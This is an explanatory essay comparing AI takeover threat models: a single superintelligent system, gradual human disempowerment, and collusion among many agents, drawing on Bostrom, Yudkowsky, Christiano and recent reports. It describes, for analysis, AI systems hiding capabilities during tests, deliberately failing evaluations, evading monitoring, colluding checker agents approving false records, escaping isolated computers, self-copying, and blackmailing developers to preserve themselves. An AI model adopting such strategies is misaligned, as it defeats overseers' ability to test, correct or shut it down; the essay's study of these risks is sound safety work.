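# How AI could take over: single-system takeover, gradual displacement and collusion among many agents compared

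## What a takeover threat model is and how the main ones differ

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems with goals that people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. AI safety researchers have described several ways it could happen. Some expect a single system to quickly overpower everyone else. Others expect people to hand over work and decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, and a third group worries about large numbers of AI systems cooperating against the people in charge of them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) dates the fear of machines taking over to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing later cited when he wrote about machines taking control.

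If AI systems ran every government and large company for purposes that people would reject on reflection, that would count as a takeover in this sense, even if people lived comfortably. A takeover does not require a war, human extinction or a machine far smarter than people.

Policymakers more often use the term "loss of control", which overlaps with takeover but isn't the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control is "active" when the systems themselves undermine oversight and "passive" when people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. It defines control as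 the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control when AI disrupts what they rely on, even if no AI gains control. Takeover is narrower than this, because AI systems have to end up making the decisions.

A threat model is a stated causal path from AI, as people build and use it, to a catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, divides it into a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to disaster. Both must concern the same kind of AI. A writer can easily start with a program trained to predict text and finish with a flawless strategist without explaining how one became the other.

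In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, DeepMind's AGI safety team (2022) gave a worked example that some of its members could agree on. In their development model, companies scale up neural networks, fine-tune them on human ratings and need few further breakthroughs. In their risk model, the system learns during fine-tuning to choose plans whose results score well on a measure its designers never intended. It then seeks power and hides that it is doing so, and key decision-makers respond inadequately to the warning signs. A main reason for writing down these steps is that critics can then dispute any one of them without disputing the others.

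Threat models of AI takeover differ on four questions: how fast AI improves, how many systems take part, what goals those systems have, and why people fail to stop them. In 2021 two researchers sorted seven published scenarios by the first three. The answers constrain each other. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within weeks, people have hardly any time to respond, so the fourth question needs little discussion. A scenario that runs over ten years has to explain why people who could see trouble coming kept deploying the technology. There is no agreed catalogue of these models yet. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*, a review begun with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is an attempt at one, prompted by the concern that researchers and policymakers may be working from different or unexamined threat models.

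### One port, three routes

Suppose a container port hands its logistics to an AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps. The agent books berths, moves cranes and pays suppliers. One trained model can run as thousands of agents at once.

In a *single-system takeover*, the port's AI becomes superintelligent, far better than people at practically every intellectual task, before any comparable system exists. It may do this by rewriting its own software. It keeps the ships moving while it works out how to copy itself elsewhere, raise money and disable opposition, and it acts openly only once nobody can resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to achieve complete world domination. It hardly matters that the AI started in a port, since a system of that ability could have started in a weather service.

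In *gradual displacement*, people lose control through decisions that look like good management for most of the process, and no machine has to defeat them. Suppose a port buys an AI to schedule berths, then others to run the cranes, process customs paperwork and negotiate contracts. Rival ports do the same, so going back would mean losing traffic. The managers who knew how to run the harbour by hand retire. When the port authority finally objects to how the systems run the port, it finds that the shippers, insurers and customs offices it deals with are also AI systems, and that nobody on its staff can berth a ship. Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that such a loss of control could become permanent even if no AI ever sought power, which they called gradual disempowerment.

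The third route is *collusion*, in which AI agents cooperate against the interests or instructions of the people responsible for them. Suppose thousands of agents run the port, including some that check the others, and none of them could outwit the staff alone. If the checking agents approve false records, the crane agents and the payment agents can divert equipment and money for months, and similar agents at the power company or the coastguard could join them. Their number and the positions they already hold make up for their limited individual ability.

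| Route | Pace | Systems involved | What they want | Why people fail to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system takeover | Usually a sudden jump in ability | One that matters | Almost anything that power would help with | There is no time, and nothing can match the system |
| Gradual displacement | Years or decades | Many, often from rival developers | Easily measured targets such as profit; power-seeking is optional | Each step pays, and whoever stops alone loses to rivals |
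| Collusion | Slow or fast | Many agents acting together | Goals compatible with each other and at odds with their operators' | The agents that should raise the alarm take part |

### Wrong goals and the use of power

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI pursues and what its developers or users want. Researchers call it "outer" if the training objective was wrong. For example, a port that rewards its AI for containers *recorded* as delivered may get excellent records even if many containers never arrive. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a real case in which researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct but did not become more accurate.

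Misalignment is "inner" if the AI learned a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the standard example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. The agent had performed perfectly in training, so the error appeared only when conditions changed.

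DeepMind's team used a similar distinction. It asked whether people gave bad feedback on the training data ("specification gaming") or whether the system competently pursued the wrong goal in situations outside that data ("goal misgeneralisation"). The line between the two is not sharp. The team acknowledged that a single badly scored example among a huge number would put a failure in the first class, even if that example made no difference. Five of the threat models it reviewed relied substantially on both causes, and the team thought they would still hold if either cause were removed. A takeover story therefore seldom depends on whether the misalignment is outer or inner.

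An AI with the wrong goal will not necessarily take over. Safety measures might still keep it following instructions, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The argument linking misalignment to takeover is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps worthwhile.

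Three versions of the port's AI could have different goals. The first aims to move as many containers as possible, the second to burn as little fuel as possible, and the third to keep the complaints register empty. These goals have almost nothing in common and would often conflict. Yet each AI will probably fail at its goal if somebody switches it off or retrains it, and each would do better with more money, computing power and control over the harbour. An agent that plans well enough can work this out whatever its goal. Uuk and colleagues state the general thesis that an agent pursuing any objective strongly enough is likely to gather resources, protect its own existence and fend off interference, since these help with nearly any aim. Behaviour that gains or keeps power for this reason is called *influence-seeking*.

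The thesis applies only to an agent that cares about results in the world over a period long enough for power to become useful, and that judges seeking power to be better than simply doing its job. A port AI that cares only about tonight's berthing plan has little reason to acquire a bank account. The thesis also does not establish that training will produce such power-seeking agents.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether training would produce systems that seek influence. He worried that it would, partly because a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. An influence-seeking system would also score well in training, since scoring well is how it gets more influence. However, training makes small changes to systems that already perform well, so it might settle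 on roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. Christiano found this only partly reassuring, because once a system is that sophisticated and still has an imperfect idea of its goal, a little more influence-seeking may raise its score as much as a better grasp of the goal would. He did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

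Experiments do not settle it either. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that would make power-seeking dangerous, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. They judged the evidence for loss of control from power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. They warn against reading this rating as a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The evidence was mixed on autonomous replication and leaned against situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would carry over from the laboratory to real use. They also covered only models available up to mid-2025, so the rating is a poor guide to later systems.

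### Pace, dominance and the chance to recover

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. A *unipolar* world has one dominant AI or power, and a *multipolar* world has several of comparable strength. Fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome tend to go together, because a developer that is a few weeks ahead may become impossible to catch before its rivals can copy it, but either can happen without the other. A fast takeoff could produce several comparable systems if their makers shared the breakthrough, and one developer could gradually become dominant during a slow takeoff.

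Pace also affects where problems appear. Christiano thought the basic problems would be much the same under a fast takeoff, except that they would play out inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. That affects whether outsiders get a *warning shot*, a smaller failure that reveals the danger while people can still correct it. The *point of no return* is the moment after which people cannot regain control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning shots places this transition between levels 3 and 4 of its scale. At level 3, several signals may converge, and people can still change course. At level 4, the system may be concealing what it does and working against its safeguards, and the ability to change course may start to break down. The scale suits a system that resists its operators, but it is harder to apply to displacement, where there may be no concealment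 and where little appears to change from one year to the next.

A takeover also differs from a disaster that people recover from. If a fault shut down forty ports for a month, people could go hungry and some would die, but the ports would eventually reopen. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. The mildest class, "deviation", covers harm too small to count as a national-level event in US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with extinction. The paper leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain to place, so the strict class doesn't cover a takeover that leaves people alive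 and fed but without power.

Gruetzemacher's division suits the present purpose better. He separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and notes that the impossible ones might leave people permanently marginalised rather than extinct. Only the costly cases call for an emergency response. He proposes escalating measures against an AI that fights back, up to shutting down power grids. For accidental loss of control, in which he includes gradual disempowerment, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt a stock market. A circuit-breaker makes sense for port agents caught in a runaway bidding war, but it seems much less useful against slow dependence, because tripping it would also stop the food deliveries.

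### Easiest and likeliest are separate questions

People arguing about these routes often fail to distinguish the route that becomes possible with the least capable AI from the route that is most probable.

The first concerns *takeover capability*, which is how capable AI systems must be to take control given the resources and access they start with. An AI that already runs the ports, the power grid and the payroll needs much less ability than one that starts with a single rented server, because it already has most of what the other would have to seize.

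The probability of a takeover route depends on more than how capable the AI must be. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Probability depends on all three, and on whether people respond in time. An easier route can therefore be less likely than a harder one, as some invented figures show. If AI is certain to become capable enough for the easier route, but people would fail to block it only one time in fifty, its probability is 2%. If the harder route needs much more capable AI, which has only an even chance of ever existing, and people would fail to stop it one time in five, its probability is 10%. The order could reverse over just the years when AI is still near human level, because the AI that the harder route needs might not exist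 yet.

Two published claims sound alike, but one is about how capable AI must be and the other is about probability. Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose degrees of control through AI far below superintelligence. This claim rests on their broad definition of loss of control, which includes much less than a takeover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* contains the judgement that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as AI models exert influence across society and the economy. That judgement concerns how loss of control begins, and a gradual start is compatible with any of the three routes.

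The routes can also combine. If a port authority spends ten years replacing its managers with AI agents, it also puts those agents where they could collude. If a single system pulled ahead late in the process, much of the world's machinery would already be under computer control. DeepMind's team expected many AI systems to be present in every realistic threat model, and it kept a separate category for cases in which their interactions cause the catastrophe. Christiano's account, which readers often summarise as the gradual story, is gradual only in its first half. In the second half, automated systems fail in a rapid cascade, and the influence-seeking systems that remain are too sophisticated for people to remove.

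## Takeover by a single system in Yudkowsky and Bostrom, from 2008

The argument for single-system takeover dates from the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. Bostrom developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky returned to it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expected attempts to align advanced AI to fail.

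The argument has four premises. First, an AI that can do AI research may improve itself very quickly. Second, a highly intelligent system can have goals that people would reject. Third, such a system has good reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Fourth, the first system to improve itself this way may gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. If all four hold, and if power helps with almost any goal, the first superintelligence could take over even if its makers tested it carefully and liked the results. A critic needs to refute only one premise. For example, a superintelligence with good goals would not be a threat, and one with bad goals might achieve little against a dozen equally able rivals.

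### How fast a system could improve itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses that term for everything from people doing almost all of the research to AI doing most of it. Under this broad definition, AI can already be improving itself even if no explosion is under way.

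Yudkowsky's case for an explosion relies on the idea of a threshold. His post *Cascades Cycles Insight* describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the number *k* measures how many new splittings each one causes on average. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. The builders had added layers at a steady pace, but one more layer was enough to make the reaction grow. AI research might have a similar threshold, at which each improvement to a system leads it to find, on average, slightly more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact.

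He also thought that people overestimate the differences in intelligence between humans. In his view, a dull person and Albert Einstein are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could spend years below the human range, where everyone would dismiss it as stupid, and then pass through the whole range in about a month.

Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula:

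*Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is how much skilled design effort goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the formula qualitative because there are no agreed units for either quantity or for intelligence. It is still useful for working out what different assumptions imply.

The effort to improve an AI system can come from the system itself, the project that owns it or the rest of the world. At first, nearly all of it comes from people. Bostrom uses *crossover* to mean the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into its next improvement.

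Suppose the system has passed this point and supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence *I*. Let *I* start at 1, and let the growth constant *k* (not Fermi's *k*) be 0.5 a year. How *I* then grows depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

If recalcitrance stays constant, then *dI/dt = kI*, so a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. This gives exponential growth, *I = e^(kt)*. Intelligence doubles about every 1.4 years, which is fast but leaves people several years to notice and respond.

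If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, each improvement makes the next one easier, and *dI/dt = kI²*, which has the solution *I = 1/(1 − kt)*. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and *I* reaches infinity after two years. A real system would run into physical limits before then, but its intelligence could still grow a great deal in the last few weeks.

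If recalcitrance rises as *I²*, then *dI/dt = k/I*, and the solution is *I = √(1 + 2kt)*. When the system's intelligence doubles, it puts in twice the effort, but improvement is four times as hard, so it progresses half as fast. The system keeps improving itself, but there is no intelligence explosion.

| Recalcitrance as the system improves | Years until *I* = 2 | Years until *I* = 4 | Years until *I* = 8 |
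|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Stays constant | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Rises as *I²* | 3 | 15 | 63 |

Bostrom works through constant and falling recalcitrance but not the slow case, which follows from the same formula. Even a milder rise in recalcitrance, in direct proportion to *I*, would turn exponential growth into growth by a fixed amount each year. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if recalcitrance stays roughly flat or falls.

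Bostrom gives an example of how much the crossover could matter. He supposes that people put in constant effort and that the system's ability doubles every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to be falling already. At the crossover, the system contributes as much as everyone else combined, so the total effort has doubled. The next doubling of ability takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover.

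Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. There might be a *hardware overhang*, with enough computing power already available to run huge numbers of copies of a new system at high speed. There might also be a *content overhang*, which he illustrated with a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. A single missing insight might also hold AI back for years, and the system could then jump from below human level to far above it once somebody found that insight. One reason to expect higher recalcitrance is that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Bostrom compared the overall pattern to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges go quickly, the middle is slow and the last pieces are easy again. He concluded that a fast or medium takeoff looked more likely,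 but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is therefore compatible with the view that a mind devoted to making paperclips isn't fully rational, because such a mind could still plan extremely well. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system whose goal was to be stupid and which could rewrite itself would probably not stay intelligent for long.

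Yudkowsky made the same point by arguing that all human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. He thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. People who ask what "an AI" would want are usually imagining a person. He also criticised pessimists for assuming that an AI would do something because it could. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the example of someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. Claiming that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could is the same mistake, since the claim needs a separate argument about motive.

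Yudkowsky argued that being able to rewrite its goals does not give a superintelligent system a reason to do so. He was answering the common objection that such a system would recognise a silly goal and change it. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people stay alive. Bostrom adds that an agent will usually try to protect its final goals from change, since they are more likely to be achieved if it still has them later. But an agent might sometimes change a goal, for example to make itself trustworthy to a trading partner.

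The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom argued that bad goals are likely because good ones are hard to program. Writing code that measures human flourishing is far harder than writing code that counts digits of pi, so a programmer in a hurry would choose something simple and meaningless. This reasoning is outdated in one respect, because developers of large language models do not write a final goal in code. They train the models on an enormous amount of human writing, from which a model can learn a good deal about what people mean by flourishing.

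However, Bostrom had already pointed out that an AI could understand what people want without wanting it too. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make people happy, and it finds that the most reliable way is to put electrodes in their brains. It may know that its programmers did not mean this, but it would do it anyway, because it has the goal they actually gave it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky moved the difficulty from programming to training. He argued that rewarding a system for hitting a target does not ensure that the system will come to care about that target. This is the inner misalignment of the coin-collecting agent on a much larger scale. It is therefore hard to dispute that intelligent systems could have bad goals, but whether training will usually produce such systems depends on how training works, and nobody has shown that it will.

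### Concealment while weak

Developers could try to guard against bad goals by testing the AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom thought this plan had a basic flaw, because a sufficiently intelligent system with bad goals would also behave well in the test so that its developers would release it. He called the later change in behaviour the *treacherous turn*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters.

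The same reasoning applies to tests of ability. If developers plan to slow down when an AI reaches a certain level, the AI has a reason to fail some of the harder questions on purpose. If they secretly monitor its internal workings, a capable enough system may suspect this and adjust its thinking.

Bostrom wrote that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and described how an industry could miss the danger. In his scenario, early driverless vehicles crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. After some years, everybody has learned from real data that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. A research group then tests a much more general system, sees it behave very well and releases it, although the pattern no longer holds at that level of ability.

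A treacherous turn can happen without a secret plan at the start. An AI whose goal is to please the project's sponsor may do so honestly for years by giving good answers and making money. Its behaviour changes when it becomes clever enough to discover a more reliable method, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. An AI could also deceive its makers without caring about its own survival. If it expects them to build a successor with similar goals, it could deliberately malfunction in a way that misleads them into trusting the next system more.

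If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good goals, since a system with bad goals would also behave well. His argument assumes that the AI hides its intentions skilfully from the first moment it has a reason to. A system could instead be clumsy at deceiving its makers at first and keep getting caught. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems resorted to hacking or to blackmailing their developers to preserve themselves. Researchers saw this misbehaviour while the systems were still weak, which would not happen in a pure treacherous turn. The tests cannot show how many systems had similar tendencies and hid them, but they suggest that people may get some warning. How long the warning lasts depends on how fast the AI improves. If recalcitrance is falling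 as 1/*I*, a system could go from clumsy to expert deception between two rounds of testing.

### Whether the leader gets a decisive advantage

Whether the leading project gets a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and crewed spaceflight. The second country was behind the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. These leads are longer than a fast takeoff, which he defines as lasting hours, days or weeks, and shorter than a slow one, which lasts many years or decades. In a fast takeoff, the leader would therefore probably finish before anyone else had started. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be in takeoff at the same time.

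The medium case is less obvious. Suppose that going from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and that one project is six months ahead. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, even though their takeoffs overlap for six months. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, whose gap grows when the first one gets over the top and starts downhill.

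Rivals can catch up with a leader by copying it, spying on it or hiring away its people. Bostrom thought these methods would work less well against an AI than against a company. A company's employees have their own interests, and some leave and take secrets with them. The parts of a single AI system could all share its goals, in which case a competitor would have no insider to bribe.

Such an advantage does not automatically lead to domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike. According to Bostrom, human organisations hold back because they disagree internally, follow rules against certain acts and dislike large gambles. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance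 of doubling it. An AI whose goal has no upper limit might accept a bet like that if the expected gain was high enough, so the nuclear example is only limited comfort.

More recently, Amadori and colleagues have described a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to build superintelligence could neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply. It might do so with cyberattacks that disable a nuclear deterrent, swarms of autonomous drones or a sudden expansion of industrial production. In this version, a government holds the advantage and the AI obeys it. Those who expect extinction mostly agree about how powerful such a system would be, but disagree that its operators could control it. The idea of a decisive advantage can therefore be used to argue either for winning a race to superintelligence or for never building it.

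### The four phases of Bostrom's scenario

Bostrom combined the premises into a takeover scenario with four phases. In the first, the *pre-criticality phase*, scientists build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence. Its programmers do most of the difficult work at first, and the system gradually takes over more of it.

The *recursive self-improvement phase* begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. Because each improvement also makes it a better designer, its ability rises rapidly. It uses its skill at AI design to acquire the other skills it lacks, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. By the end of this phase, it is far more capable than any person in all of these skills.

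In the *covert preparation phase*, the AI makes a long-term plan and hides how capable it has become. It may pretend to be docile. If its developers have kept it on an isolated computer, it may hack its way out or persuade one of them to connect it to the internet. It can then copy itself to other machines, earn or steal money, and pay people to act for it. It could also take control of automated laboratories.

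The *overt implementation phase* begins when the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might attack people directly with a weapon it has invented and spread in advance. Bostrom's example is microscopic factories that release nerve gas everywhere at once. He also describes an AI that is sure nobody can interfere. It ignores people and covers the planet with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, and humanity dies because its habitat is gone.

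Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's account of how a program on a computer could produce a new kind of weapon. In it, the AI works out how to design proteins that perform chosen functions. It emails the corresponding DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then uses money, blackmail or deception to get somebody to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that accepts instructions, and the AI uses that machine to build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the first part might take about a week. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience that week as roughly 19,000 years.

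Bostrom noted that most of those steps need only ordinary human ability, since people trick strangers on the internet every day. The science is what requires exceptional ability. A critic might answer that biology and engineering require experiments, which fail for unexpected reasons and take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Yudkowsky responded that an intelligent system would look for another route whenever one was blocked. Bostrom similarly warned against fixating on details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any person could. This makes the scenario hard to test or refute, since disproving any one plan leaves the general claim intact. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retold it in 2025 with an AI closer to present systems.

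### Where Yudkowsky and Bostrom differ

Bostrom and Yudkowsky differ most clearly in how confident they are. Bostrom wrote in his preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and he did not rule out a slow takeoff. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treated sharp jumps in intelligence as the most probable outcome, although he admitted he could not calculate this from a confirmed theory. Christiano later argued for a slower takeoff.

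Bostrom also gave a chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes, in which no single power is in charge. He considers what happens to wages, property and population when digital minds do most of the work, and whether one power might still emerge later, through a second transition or by treaty. Part of the chapter is close to the concerns behind gradual displacement.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on the first attempt. *AGI Ruin* argues that alignment has to work the first time anyone runs an AI capable of killing everyone. Engineers normally learn from failure, as when a bridge falls down and they build the next one differently. If the failure kills everybody, nobody is left to learn from it, and experience with weaker systems may not carry over because the most serious problems appear only at the dangerous level. Bostrom also warns in his preface that people will probably get only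 one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it. The two differ mainly in what they allow for if the jump is less sudden.

In 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished strategies by how many people have to cooperate for them to work. If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, it may be enough for most developers to build safe systems, with laws to restrain the rest. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, the majority's behaviour does not matter, and one project has to build a safe system before anyone else builds a less careful one. He recommended preparing for a fast takeoff, because that work would still be useful if progress is slow, whereas plans made for slow progress could fail completely in a fast takeoff. This advice is sensible for technical research but less clearly so for policy, because believing that the first project determines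 the outcome gives every project a reason to hurry.

### Hanson's objection

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated these claims with Yudkowsky online. Hanson objected that progress is spread over many firms. A company that finds a better method usually sells it, licenses it or sees competitors copy it, and it relies on tools and discoveries from elsewhere. To take over the world from a basement or a single laboratory, an AI project would have to advance faster than the rest of the economy combined, without the benefit of most of the world's ideas. On this view, AI might transform everything without any single system getting far ahead.

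Hanson, like his opponent in the debate, could imagine extremely rapid change. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another change on the same scale would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. The two debaters disagreed about whether the rapid change would happen inside one project or across the economy as a whole.

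Yudkowsky replied that the economic record comes from a period in which human brains hardly changed. People improved their tools, institutions and knowledge, but no firm ever redesigned the minds of its own researchers. An AI that could do this would use each gain directly to make the next one, without waiting for anyone to trade with it. He also used the reactor example to show that the repeating cycles economists measure can behave very differently once they cross a threshold.

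His own historical example was that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans reached speech, technology and abstract thought a little earlier and ended up with all the power. The example supports him less clearly than it may seem. Bostrom points out in his preface that humans had a modest advantage in intelligence, which compounded because each generation built on what earlier ones had achieved. Much of humans' power came from knowledge that large numbers of people shared, which is closer to Hanson's picture. Humans also took tens of thousands of years to spread across most of the globe.

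Yudkowsky's reply shows that past economic growth cannot rule out a sudden local jump. It does not show that one will occur, which would also require the gains to stay inside the project that made them. Several years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the main issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gets from applying the intelligence it has. This is nearly the same as asking how recalcitrance changes, and neither side in 2008 had measurements that could answer that question.

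Amadori and colleagues note a marked increase since then in the number of organisations that openly aim to build superintelligence, including Meta and Alibaba. So far, this fits Hanson's view of how AI would develop. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens after AI takes over the research, and having many developers before that point is compatible with either view.

### What recent AI progress shows about self-improvement

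At the crossover, the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. By Bostrom's formula, progress should then be about twice as fast as people could achieve alone, if recalcitrance has not changed. The useful measurement is therefore the pace of research as a whole. A developer that says its AI does much of the research has not shown that the AI has reached the crossover. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, an AI that writes all the code instantly would make research at most twice as fast.

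According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine answer this point by arguing that when a shortage of chips or energy becomes the main obstacle, AI could speed up the design and production of better chips. That is possible, but building a chip factory takes much longer than rewriting a program. Bostrom himself expected growth that depends on physical construction to be slower than growth from better algorithms.

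Measurements of AI ability show rapid growth. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work without help, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. Amadori and colleagues cite its earlier finding that this length doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction that March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Doubling could have become faster because AI had begun to speed up its own development, or because developers spent more on chips and hired more researchers, so the trend does not show how much of the effort came from AI. Task length also differs from the *I* in Bostrom's formula, so a steady doubling of task length does not show whether recalcitrance is constant, falling or rising.

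Two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance look weaker than they did in 2014. His content overhang depended on an AI reaching human level before it had read the world's libraries. Developers instead trained language models on a large part of the internet when the models were still far below human level, so much of that gain has already been made. The hardware overhang has also shrunk. Bostrom calculated that a project could expand a system that ran on a personal computer by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but warned that a system that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. Leading developers now train their models in enormous data centres.

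Some of the overhang remains, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer that has just finished training can use the same machines to run a great many copies and set them all to work on AI research. This would raise optimization power suddenly even if recalcitrance did not fall. The "single system" in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's argument would then be, in practice, thousands of agents running on one company's computers.

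## Christiano's account of gradual and then sudden loss of control, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, Christiano argued that AI would have changed the economy enormously before any system could take over, and he described how people might lose control anyway. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had mostly imagined one extremely capable system appearing in a world that otherwise looked ordinary.

### Slow takeoff as a measurable claim

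In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Anyone could check this against economic statistics. Similarly, he expected an eight-year doubling to come before the first two-year doubling.

Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In 2021 Christiano put actual growth at 3–4%, a rate at which output doubles in roughly 20 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. If one doubling took four years, the next two years and the next one year, output would be eight times as large after seven years. If the pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into the eighth year, as happens in Bostrom's formula when recalcitrance falls. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists Christiano's definition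 next to Bostrom's. Bostrom would call much of what Christiano calls slow "moderate", his term for a takeoff that takes months or years.

The two sides can therefore agree that the end of the process will be very fast. Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that they mostly disagree about what happens before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then. AI that could produce growth of 50% a year would probably arrive years before AI that could produce 100%.

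His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will build it first. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised $5 billion to train one that merely transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A government could have done the same to gain a military advantage. The company with the best AI would then face rivals whose AI was almost as good and was already designing their weapons and running their factories.

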